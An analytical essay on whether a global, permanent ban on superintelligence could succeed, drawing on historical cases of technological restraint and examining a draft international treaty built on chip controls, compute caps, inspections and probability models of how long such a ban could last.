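Dolly the sheep, born in July 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult's body cell. Scientists put the cell's nucleus into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed, then implanted the embryo in a ewe. After they announced the result in February 1997, human cloning suddenly looked possible. Supporters appealed to reproductive freedom or hoped to help infertile couples, according to *The global governance of human cloning*. The media scholar David Karpf recalls in *the myth of technological inevitability* that between 1997 and 2002 WIRED routinely presented cloning as the future. Nathan Myhrvold, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, called fear of clones "just another form of racism" in an essay for the magazine.

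Governments opposed human cloning. *Using a moot to develop students' understanding of human cloning* describes how the American president called it "morally unacceptable" and the British regulator said it would not license anyone to treat patients with it. Many countries then passed bans. Reproductive cloning is not illegal everywhere, although *Research and therapy with induced pluripotent stem cells (iPSCs)* claims that it is. A 2004 review of the world's cloning laws was titled *Variations and voids*, and the United States has no federal law against reproductive cloning.

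Cloning a person would also be dangerous and bring little benefit. In most mammals, only 1 to 3 percent of attempts produce a live birth, and *Reprogramming mechanism dissection and trophoblast replacement application* links these low rates to abnormal development. At a 2 percent success rate, a laboratory would need about fifty embryos for each baby. Most infertile couples have better options, such as ordinary fertility treatment or a donor. Cloning therefore never offered the quick and unique advantage that Barnett and colleagues think makes a technology unstoppable.

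Nobody has shown that they have cloned a person, so as far as anyone knows, this restraint has been complete for thirty years. But it applies only to making cloned babies, not to cloning embryos. In 2013 researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo. *Would You Clone Yourself for a Cure?* (2026), a press release from the South Korean company Clonell, describes plans to grow cloned embryos for seven days and use their cells as treatments. If this research succeeds, it will also make it easier to clone a person.

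### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that the resulting person can pass on to their children. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had done this with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. Twin girls had been born from embryos in which he had tried to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. A third baby apparently followed in 2019.

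China already prohibited this, but He Jiankui hid what he was doing. According to Chinese investigators quoted in *Making sense of it all*, he organised a secret team in 2016, forged ethics papers and recruited eight couples. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so his team sent healthy people to take the blood tests in their place. The official investigation began only after the twins were born.

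According to *Human genome editing*, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China had no specific law against implanting edited embryos, so it introduced one. *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond* describes a new article on embryo research in the 2020 civil code and an amendment to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021.

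Other countries have also tightened their rules. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* summarises an older survey of 39 countries, which found that 25 banned human genome editing by law and four, including China and Japan, by weaker guidelines. Japan's parliament has since passed a law, in July 2026. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that anyone who breaks it by implanting an edited embryo will face up to ten years in prison. There is no binding worldwide agreement, and *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* calls global governance fragmented and largely voluntary. The World Health Organization published a framework in 2021 and planned to review it after three years, but no assessment had appeared by the end of 2025.

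Meanwhile, demand for editing embryos is growing. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a couple who have spent years trying to have a child without the mother's mutation, which causes growths in the gut that can become cancerous. Many families avoid this problem by testing embryos and choosing a healthy one, but this couple has found only one, and the pregnancy ended in a miscarriage. They invested in Origin Genomics, a New York company that hopes to persuade Congress to lift the American ban. Some people want more than healthy children. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley where participants also discussed engineering smarter and stronger human beings.

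He Jiankui remains the only person known to have broken the ban, but the ban may not last. Much of the opposition is about safety, and newer tools edit DNA more accurately than the ones he used. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* quotes the organisers of an international summit on gene editing, who said even in 2018 that the risks were too great "at this time" but that scientists should start defining a path towards clinical trials. People who object to designing children at all would still object to a perfectly safe procedure, but they may be too few to keep it illegal everywhere.

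### Biological weapons

By the 1960s both the United States and the Soviet Union had large programmes to turn diseases into weapons. President Nixon ended the American one in 1969. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned the use of biological weapons in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling them. Nearly every country has joined the convention.

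Armies lost less than it might seem by giving up biological weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them. The most powerful countries also had nuclear weapons instead. Most people find spreading disease on purpose abhorrent. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* ranks the treaties and taboos against biological weapons among the strongest, and notes that no country openly has a programme.

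But the Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. It employed tens of thousands of people in the programme and hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted the violation in 1992.

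The convention has no inspectors, and from the outside a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too. They took a large risk for weapons of doubtful military value, which is a bad sign for any treaty restricting a technology that states want much more than those weapons.

No state is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale since Japan did in China during the Second World War. That is an important success in preventing use, but the ban on development failed immediately and kept failing for about twenty years. The Biological Weapons Convention also allows research for protective and peaceful purposes, so knowledge of dangerous diseases has kept growing.

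### Nuclear weapons

Countries have restrained the spread of nuclear weapons, though nobody held back their invention. The United States tested the first one in July 1945, less than seven years after scientists in Germany split the uranium atom. In March 1963, when four states had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy feared that ten might have them by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, but nine have them today.

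Many more states have considered building nuclear weapons than the nine that have them today. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas puts the number of programmes that states started or considered at 31 to 38. If each belonged to a different state, 22 to 29 states gave up. South Africa dismantled bombs it had already built.

States gave up on nuclear weapons for several reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 committed nearly every other country not to acquire them and to accept inspections. Bombs need enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large plants that are hard to hide. American promises to defend countries such as West Germany and Japan gave them a substitute for a bomb of their own.

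Restraint also limited how advanced the weapons became. AI Impacts notes that the most powerful bomb ever tested exploded in 1961, and that the weapons of India, Pakistan and North Korea seem similar to American and Soviet ones from the 1940s and 1950s. It also counts only the United States and France as having developed the bomb independently, which suggests copying a weapon is much easier than inventing one. According to Maas, the physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it was never built.

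Nuclear nonproliferation is the most impressive of the four cases, because nuclear weapons are extremely valuable to the states that have them. But the strongest states mostly restrained others while keeping their own arsenals. To avoid an intelligence explosion, they would have to refuse the technology themselves.

### The wider record and its gaps

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* has looked for other cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. It also lists human genetic engineering and several kinds of weapon as plausible cases that the group has not studied.

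AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth as much. It also reports that safety rules made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Regulators can block such valuable technologies partly because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for rejecting something that would have gone well.

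But a technology can benefit the world without tempting anyone in particular to develop it. For example, no company can charge the world for a cooler climate. AI Impacts considers this the main reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. By contrast, a company that builds a useful AI system can sell it.

Maas thinks historians undercount cases of restraint because weapons that states cancelled are remembered less than those they built, and because people later assume the cancelled projects could never have worked. His examples include radiological weapons and military weather control. He has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many still need investigation.

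He is probably right about the footnotes, but such a list also has the opposite problem, because it includes cases where people seem to have held back and omits those where they tried and failed. If all 160 candidates were genuine, the success rate would be 80 percent with 200 attempts at restraint, but only 8 percent with 2,000.

Many of the candidates may not be genuine cases of restraint either. Maas includes the Soviet computer network, which rival ministries blocked, and a 250-year Japanese ban on firearms, although Japanese villagers kept thousands of guns. He also suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars around 1900 because buyers thought petrol engines were more masculine, but weak batteries may have mattered more. Cases where a technology was worse or too expensive don't show whether people can refuse one for moral reasons.

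### How AI compares

Five features help explain why restraint was easier in some cases than others. The entries below are rough judgements. "Self-improving AI" means AI systems that could do AI research without people.

| Technology | Advantage to the user | Substitutes | Visibility of the work | Capable actors | Moral revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | Good | Low before a birth | Many laboratories | Strong |
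| Gene-edited babies | Small so far, and slow | Good for most couples | Low before a birth | Many laboratories | Strong but weakening |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Good | Low | Many states | Very strong |
| Nuclear weapons | Large and quick | An ally's protection | High | Dozens of states | Strong against use, weaker against possession |
| Self-improving AI | Large and quick | Poor | Mixed | Few now, probably more later | Weak so far |

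**Advantage.** AI is a poor candidate for restraint on this criterion, because both companies and states expect to gain a great deal from it quickly. AI Impacts objects that policymakers don't know they will gain this much. They have only been told so, and people have made similar promises about many technologies. This argument is weaker than it was in 2023, because AI systems now do a lot of paid work. A stronger objection is that superintelligence might be no advantage to an owner who lost control of it, but as in the race between two states, this risk restrains only owners who believe it is real.

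**Substitutes.** AI Impacts expects a world without AGI to keep making progress in other fields, and mentions fusion power and space travel. That may be enough for a society that only wants to become richer, but not for one whose rival has automated its research, since human researchers and narrow tools would be too slow to keep up. An ally's protection could help, as it does with nuclear weapons, but the ally would need to have the AI itself.

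**Visibility.** Training a leading AI model takes a lot of computing power, and at several stages of the supply chain only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work, so governments could monitor those companies. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training an AI model may be hard to tell apart from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear power plant is recognisable early in its construction. Software is also easy to copy and send abroad. AI is easier to monitor than gene editing as long as it needs huge data centres, but would be harder to monitor if it stopped needing them.

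**Capable actors.** AI currently looks best on this feature. AI Impacts argues that most innovation in an industry happens in a few places, and that if regulation crushes one of them, the work usually doesn't just move to another country. During the covid pandemic, for example, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines were less effective. But the number of capable actors is likely to rise as computing gets cheaper. AI Impacts replies that money and talent would leave the field during a long pause, so algorithms would improve much more slowly. That would help, but chips would still improve for other reasons.

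**Moral revulsion.** Few people feel the revulsion toward an AI laboratory that they feel toward one that breeds plague. A taboo would also be hard to establish because AI research is a large, respected field in which many people have built careers. Even established taboos among scientists can be fragile. AI Impacts describes how the number of papers on geoengineering rose more than twentyfold in two years after the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on researching it.

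But public opinion could change faster than anything else in the table. The Chernobyl disaster was a good reason to build safer reactors, but it led much of the public to oppose nuclear reactors altogether. A serious AI accident could turn the public against AI in the same way, if it happened before an intelligence explosion and was small enough for humanity to survive.

AI offers a large and quick advantage, as nuclear weapons do, but it doesn't provoke the moral revulsion that helps hold back the other three technologies. Maas is also cautious about AI, noting that people found it easier to give up technologies that took a long time to develop, made no money along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI companies earn money at every stage and compete with one another. Restraint might still work while only a few companies can do the research, so governments that want to act have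 a reason to do so early.

### Refusing to use and refusing to know

In all four main cases, governments mostly restricted use and let knowledge grow. Some countries let scientists clone human embryos for research, and Japan's new law allows basic research on gene-edited embryos if the government has 60 days to examine the plans first. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons still train nuclear engineers.

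The world has come closer to refusing to study geoengineering at all. Opponents have stopped even small experiments, partly because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, which nobody can do without experiments. Nuclear power is an intermediate case, because builders who completed fewer plants also learned less about making them cheap and safe.

Restricting only the use of AI, and not research on it, would be a weak safeguard against an intelligence explosion. A fertility clinic can study edited embryos for years without taking the separate, deliberate step of implanting one. But a company that tests whether its AI system can do AI research is already using it to do some. A ban would therefore have to cover much of the research itself, and there are few historical examples of that.

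### From decades to centuries

According to AI Impacts, most global pauses in the historical record have lasted about fifty years. It considers this useful evidence about whether a pause could last a hundred years, but much weaker evidence about a thousand. For example, a ban with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has a 61 percent chance of lasting fifty years, while a ban with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of failing has a 95 percent chance. Both are likely to last fifty years, so lasting that long is weak evidence of which kind of ban it is. But the weaker ban has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years, while the stronger one has more than a 1 in 3 chance.

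Adding up the years from several bans would help only if the bans were alike. If a single violation counts as failure, the four main cases are not encouraging. The Soviet Union violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, and He Jiankui edited embryos about six years after scientists first showed that CRISPR could be used for editing. Only the refusal to clone people seems unbroken, and human cloning offered the least benefit of the four technologies.

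Matthew Barnett of Mechanize accepts that steadily tighter regulation might stop AI research for fifty years, but thinks stopping it for a thousand would require something more drastic. AI Impacts doubts that a worldwide police state would last longer than ordinary laws, because each generation has to persuade the next to keep any institution. That view is sensible, but it makes lasting a thousand years look unlikely. If each generation lasted 25 years and had a 95 percent chance of persuading the next, an institution would have about a 13 percent chance of surviving for forty generations. The Geneva Protocol, the oldest of the agreements described here, has lasted for about four generations, and it banned only the use of biological weapons.

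## What a worldwide ban on superintelligence would have to do

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom considers whether a civilisation could decide to stop developing technology beyond a certain level. He lists four difficulties:

1. Enough people have to become unwilling to continue, although research and innovation seem unstoppable at present.
2. The decision has to bind every country and leave no underground group able to carry on.
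3. Nobody may overturn it, even over tens of thousands of years.
4. Whatever achieves the first three must not itself transform the human condition. Mind-control technology or intensive worldwide surveillance might change people's lives as much as the technology they had given up.

Bostrom was writing about technology in general. A ban on superintelligence would require people to give up less, because doctors and physicists could continue most of their work. But it would be harder to police than an end to all research, since officials would have to distinguish forbidden AI research from related computing that was still allowed. The ban would also have to take effect and include every capable country before the question of permanence arose.

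A law that banned only superintelligence could also come too late, since an intelligence explosion may start before any system is superintelligent. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) therefore propose halting progress before any system can automate AI research. Their draft treaty has fifteen articles and enough detail to show what a ban would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that began with technical safety research. MIRI turned towards policy from mid-2023 because it fears that companies will build advanced AI before anyone knows how to make it safe (*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025).

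### Why the plans start with chips

AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power. Someone can memorise an algorithm and take it to another country, but computing power depends on specialised chips, which are hard to make and hard to hide in large numbers.

Only a few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan has about 90 percent of the market for making their main processors. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could therefore count new chips as they left a small number of factories.

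Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that are in one place or closely connected. An H100, the Nvidia chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit of measurement, draws about 700 watts. A site with 100,000 of them draws about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, and satellites can detect its power lines, substations and heat. Intelligence services can probably find sites a tenth of that size.

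Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. China is also building its own chip industry, which would give inspectors more factories to watch. Control through chips is practical because the industry is concentrated, and it would become less practical as more countries learned to make chips.

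### What the draft agreement requires

The agreement would start with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and try to bring in every other country. A technical body would run the system day to day, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions.

**Thresholds.** The draft measures training in operations, or single steps of arithmetic. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and developers may use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs need no permission.

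By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the upper limit. Training one of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, took about four times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues would rather limit models' capabilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training. They set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

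**Registration.** Any group of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. The authorities would look for the largest groups first.

| Number of H100s | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Target for registration |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
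| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 32 years | Never |

For groups of 1,000 chips or fewer, the timetable roughly matches how long a forbidden run would take, so the authorities would find most groups before they could finish one. But the timetable conflicts with Article V, which gives countries 120 days to gather every group of more than sixteen chips into monitored facilities. According to an appendix, tracking down the smallest ones is expected to take two years.

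**Inspection.** Inspectors would also check what the registered chips were doing by using cameras, measuring power use and rerunning work that owners had declared. With current methods, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so linking the chips with slow cables would let a company run models for its customers but not train large ones. If inspectors could not tell what a facility was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

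For suspected secret sites, the draft copies the "challenge inspections" of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country has to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either of them could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, and they are the two countries most able to build superintelligence. To make up for this, the draft relies on both countries' spies and on whistleblowers, to whom it offers asylum.

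The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on ways of spreading a training run over many small sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Officials would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

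**Enforcement.** Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions first. If sanctions failed, other members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the remaining members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up or disabling its large groups of chips and its chip-making equipment.

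The draft mainly controls training because, as Scher and colleagues wrote, the AI systems of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable enough to advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. They warned that systems able to automate much of AI research would also require controls on use, which would be more invasive. The assumption behind the draft is weaker now, since Anthropic estimates that AI leads about a quarter of the company's research. An agreement signed today would probably have to monitor the use of existing models, and nobody knows how reliably inspectors could do that.

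### A halt that is meant to end

Article XV gives the draft agreement unlimited duration, but Scher and colleagues describe it as a postponement, "potentially decades" long. In the last of their six stages, the world builds superintelligence safely. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might wait until researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, strong protection against misuse was in place, and there was a single AI project that the whole world could monitor. An intelligence explosion could then follow under supervision, so the agreement would prevent one permanently only if these conditions were never met.

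A permanent ban could use the same registers and inspectors but would leave out the last two stages. Long before a temporary halt ends, companies have a reason to keep their chips and staff, and governments have a reason to stay close to the frontier so they can restart quickly. A permanent ban could close the chip factories. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled both the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the industry. They decided against this because they think inspectors can keep track of the chips and because the chips have other uses.

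A shorter halt would be easier to agree on. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, with a limit on computing power as its main instrument. But software can keep improving under such a limit. Suppose a halt restricts training for five years but leaves research alone, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. When the halt ends, the same chips can do 243 times as much as before, so the world gets five years of progress almost at once. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might still reduce the risk substantially, since people could spend the time on safety, but they doubt it would be long enough.

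A halt that left some countries out would be even shorter. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about anyone else, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### How software progress wears away a cap

A fixed cap on training becomes weaker every year that software improves. Suppose a dangerous system would take 10^27 operations to train with today's algorithms, and the cap is 10^24. The cap then leaves a safety margin of a factor of 1,000. If algorithms become k times as efficient each year, the margin is gone after

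ln(1,000)/ln(k)

years. Scher and colleagues use a k of 3, from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) by Anson Ho and colleagues, which gives 6.3 years.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a rate of 2.5 for initial training alone and about 10 for all kinds of improvement. The second rate is higher mainly because it covers more. It is also more relevant to a ban, because a dangerous system is a threat whichever kind of improvement made it dangerous. But some advances help large training runs much more than small ones, so progress might be slower for models kept under the cap.

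The table also includes two hypothetical rates, 6 and 60. A rate of 60 would be extraordinary, but AI systems that did most of the research might achieve it. The last two columns show the effect of a research ban that cuts progress to half or a tenth of its normal speed.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | No research ban | Half speed | A tenth of the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 7.5 years | 15 years | 75 years |
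| 3 times | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 63 years |
| 6 times | 3.9 years | 7.7 years | 39 years |
| 10 times | 3 years | 6 years | 30 years |
| 60 times | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 17 years |

Without limits on research, the cap works for less than a decade at any of these rates. This is why Scher and colleagues include a research ban, although they dislike the idea. A very effective ban could keep the cap working for the length of a person's career, but it would still eventually stop working.

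Cutting progress to a tenth of its speed would also take more than removing nine in ten researchers. If λ in the idea production function is 0.5, a tenth of the researchers produce about a third of the progress. If progress is normally threefold a year, the margin would then last about 20 years instead of 63. Progress would slow further as ideas got harder to find. The cap itself might also slow progress, because if AI research depends on large experiments, as one of the estimates by Whitfill and Wu implies, researchers who can't run them will discover less.

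Averages also hide sudden jumps in progress. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Four inventions of that size would use up the margin. Officials would have time to react to a steady decline, but perhaps not to a single discovery.

The draft allows the cap to be lowered as software improves. The head of the technical body could lower it immediately for thirty days while the Executive Council decided whether to keep the change. But each time the cap fell, inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips. The next table shows how many H100s a secret project would need to train the dangerous system within a year, if software continued to improve threefold a year.

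| Years of progress | Operations needed | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3,600 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 400 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^24 | 44 |
| 7 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 |

At the start, the project needs about a billion dollars' worth of chips at 2025 prices, and its power use would make it detectable. After four years it needs a few hundred chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether inspectors could find a group of 1,000 chips, and they expect groups below 100 to be quite difficult to find. After seven years the project fits into a group too small to register. If progress continued, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough, and Scher and colleagues think that monitoring those would be wrong even if it were possible.

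Software improvements could reach a limit before they used up the margin, which would make the cap permanent. But a thousandfold improvement is small compared with guesses that AI software could still become a million times more efficient, or more. People also learn from far less data than AI systems do, which suggests that much better algorithms are possible.

A ban could therefore last long only if it stopped almost all AI research worldwide, including research by AI systems. Chip controls give a research ban time to take effect, but they can't replace it.

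### Whether it could be enforced

A large secret project would be risky for a government. DeepSeek listed 199 authors on the paper about its V3 model. If a secret project needed as many people, and each had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody did would be only 14 percent. A government could improve those odds by choosing loyal people and watching them closely, but it would also have to hide the chips, the electricity and the building.

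Small projects are a greater threat. If five people looked for a new approach to AI that needed little computing power, the same calculation gives a 95 percent chance that nobody would report them. Scher and colleagues admit that such a group might need only ordinary hardware, and that the agreement would not be robust if another approach worked with far less computing power. Such a group is the underground movement in Bostrom's second difficulty. The best protection may be that small groups usually progress slowly without funding, colleagues or the right to publish. That protection would weaken if the group could use existing AI systems as researchers.

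Military enforcement has an even more serious problem, because bombing a data centre in China or the United States would risk a nuclear war. Scher and colleagues cite air strikes on Iraq and on Iran's nuclear sites as precedents, but neither country had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions, which shows that a determined state can sometimes accept the punishment.

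The reply is that force is meant for smaller countries and rogue groups, and that the two largest powers would comply because they feared superintelligence themselves. This is plausible if they do fear it. In the example of a race between two states, a 10 percent danger made restraint worthwhile only for a state that was at least 69 percent confident that its rival would hold back too. Inspections could provide much of that confidence, but they could not persuade a government to hold back if it thought the danger was 1 percent.

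### Abuse of power and lost benefits

A world body that tracks chips, approves computer programs and keeps a list of AI researchers could abuse its power. A government might accuse a dissident of forbidden research, or use "protective actions" as an excuse to cripple a rival's economy. The draft forbids using such actions for conquest or regime change and requires the country taking them to explain itself publicly. But the Executive Council would judge whether an action was justified, and any member could block a judgement against itself.

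Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. Without an agreement, they expect a private company to build superintelligence, leaving between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history, if anyone controlled it. They point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants, restrict exports and keep some research secret. These points are a good answer to the claim that a ban creates a danger of tyranny where none existed. They are less convincing for a permanent ban than for a temporary one, because each additional century gives some government another chance to abuse the enforcement system.

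A ban would also give up the benefits that better AI could have brought. The draft limits this loss by letting people keep using existing models and making exceptions for medicine, self-driving cars and other narrow uses. That would preserve many of the benefits people can already see, but not the gains from automating research as a whole, which in the earlier example made the economy 64 percent larger after fifty years.

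Scher and colleagues accept that loss because the alternative they fear is extinction, and they consider even a 10 percent chance of it unacceptable. Someone who thinks the risk is that high should probably agree with them. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Most did not, so a ban would have to win over many people who see a smaller danger or none.

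### Political will in 2026

The American and Chinese governments could begin a ban by imposing it on most of the industry, even if most people did not oppose superintelligence. In that respect, Bostrom's first difficulty is smaller than it looks. But both governments would have to want a ban, and Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that neither was worried enough.

A ban has some public support. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. This prohibition would be a delay rather than a permanent ban, because development could resume once those conditions were met.

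American lawmakers went further on 23 September, when they proposed a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). On the same day, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments to prohibit superintelligence without waiting for "another warning shot". Even if the bill passed, an American law would not bind anyone in China, so it would address Bostrom's second difficulty only as the first step towards an agreement.

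The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have asked for a slowdown, which is milder than a ban. Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Their approach would delay more powerful AI but assumes that the companies will keep working towards it. The companies have an obvious interest in continuing, but their support also makes a slowdown easier for politicians to defend.

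Calls for a slower pace were also made at the United Nations later that month. Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of technology. Aguirre welcomed calls there for pacing and coordination but said the situation required practical solutions.

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a slowdown. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, Axios reported. Four days later President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves, with internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and is not meant to delay or prohibit superintelligence, and Trump has promised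 never to "stifle" AI. The dialogue doesn't restrict anything either, but it matters more for a ban because it gives the two governments that would have to start one a place to discuss it. In the plan by Scher and colleagues, secure communication between the two governments comes early, well before any limits.

Negotiations on autonomous weapons show how long the later stages could take. The Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that on 21 November countries gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord but did not commit to binding rules. Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute complained that states had settled for talking about the problem "for the 14th year".

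Autonomous weapons are in some ways harder to ban than superintelligence, because armies already use them and they don't threaten to destroy their owners. An AI disaster could also speed up talks on superintelligence. But there is less time to agree on a superintelligence treaty, because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a system. If algorithms improved threefold a year for fourteen years, a system that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take about 2 × 10^20, and sixteen H100s could train it in under four hours.

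## What it would take to keep machine intelligence out permanently

Suppose every capable country joins the treaty anyway, the inspectors are competent, and a century passes without an intelligence explosion. Whether this refusal must still fail eventually, as Premise 5 implies, depends on how its chance of failure changes over time.

### How fast the hazard has to fall

The hazard is the chance that an explosion starts in a given year if none has started before. If the hazards in successive years are h₁, h₂ and so on, the chance of getting through n years without an explosion is

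(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ)

For small hazards this is very close to exp(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards and exp(−H) means 2.718 to the power −H. The chance is 82 percent if H is 0.2, 37 percent if H is 1, and about 0.005 percent if H is 10. The chance of never having an explosion therefore stays above zero only if the hazards of all future years add up to a finite number.

All four hazards in the table start at about 0.1 percent a year.

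| How the hazard changes | No explosion after 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 37% | 0.005% | 0% |
| Falls as 1/t | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| Falls as 1/t² | 61% | 40% | 37% |
| Halves every century | 82% | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the first century adds 0.1 to the total (a hundred years at 0.1 percent), the second adds 0.05 and the third 0.025, so the total never exceeds 0.2.

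The second row is surprising because the order eventually fails even though its risk falls every year. To make the hazard start at 0.1 percent, t begins at 1,000, and the chance of no explosion after n years is 1,000/(1,000 + n). An order that has survived to t = 2,000 has an even chance of surviving to 4,000, and one that has survived to 4,000 has an even chance of surviving to 8,000.

Bostrom makes the same point about a civilisation that keeps collapsing and recovering. He thinks the pattern is certain to break unless the chance of a breakout in each cycle "converges to zero at a sufficiently rapid rate", meaning fast enough that the chances over all cycles add up to a finite number. He thinks a plateau would have "a bit more staying power" than a cycle of collapses, because a very stable political system could prevent change.

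Probability alone therefore does not guarantee Premise 5. The premise holds if the hazard stays constant, falls too slowly, or falls quickly but never below some minimum above zero, however small. If the hazard halved every century but stopped falling at one in a million a year, the refusal would have an even chance of lasting about half a million years, but it would still fail eventually.

The record of long-lived institutions can't easily show that age makes them safer. Suppose half of all bans have a 1 percent chance of failing each year and the other half have a 0.1 percent chance, regardless of age. At first, 0.55 percent of all bans fail each year. After five centuries, nearly all the weaker bans have failed, and only about 0.11 percent of the survivors fail each year. A historian might conclude that bans become five times as safe with age, but the failure rate fell only because the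 weaker bans failed first.

### When extinction comes first

A refusal only has to last as long as the civilisation does. Let h be the yearly hazard of an intelligence explosion and e the yearly hazard of extinction. If both are small and constant, the chance that the explosion comes first is

h/(h + e)

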